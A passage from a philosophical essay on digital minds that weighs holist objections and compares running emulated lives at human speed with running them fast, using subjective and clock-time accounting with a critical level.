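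Shulman and Bostrom have a good reply to holists, which is that digital minds don't have to live briefly or alone. They could have deep friendships and pursue more elaborate projects than any human could. A fast community could give everyone a complete life, and a holist who measures those lives in subjective time has no reason to think less of them. But this only supports the claim that such lives are possible. Whether digital minds would hold most of the value in the future depends on whether the people who pay for the hardware want minds that live complete lives or minds that do an hour's work.

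Engineers who are unsure which theory is right could avoid much of the disagreement by running minds at human speed. Suppose they have the hardware from the last table for eighty years. They could run 1,000 people at human speed for the full eighty years, or run 1,000 eighty-year lives one after another at k = 1,000. With everyone at level 50, both options total 4 million level-years in subjective time, but in clock time the fast lives total only 4,000. Subtracting a critical level of 100 for each life leaves the human-speed option at 3.9 million on either measure, while the fast option has the same value in subjective time but −96,000 in clock time. The lives are equally complete in both options, so a holist needn't object to the slower one. But if the engineers have only an hour, nobody run at human speed would get more than an hour of experience, and only a very fast mind could have a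 whole life.
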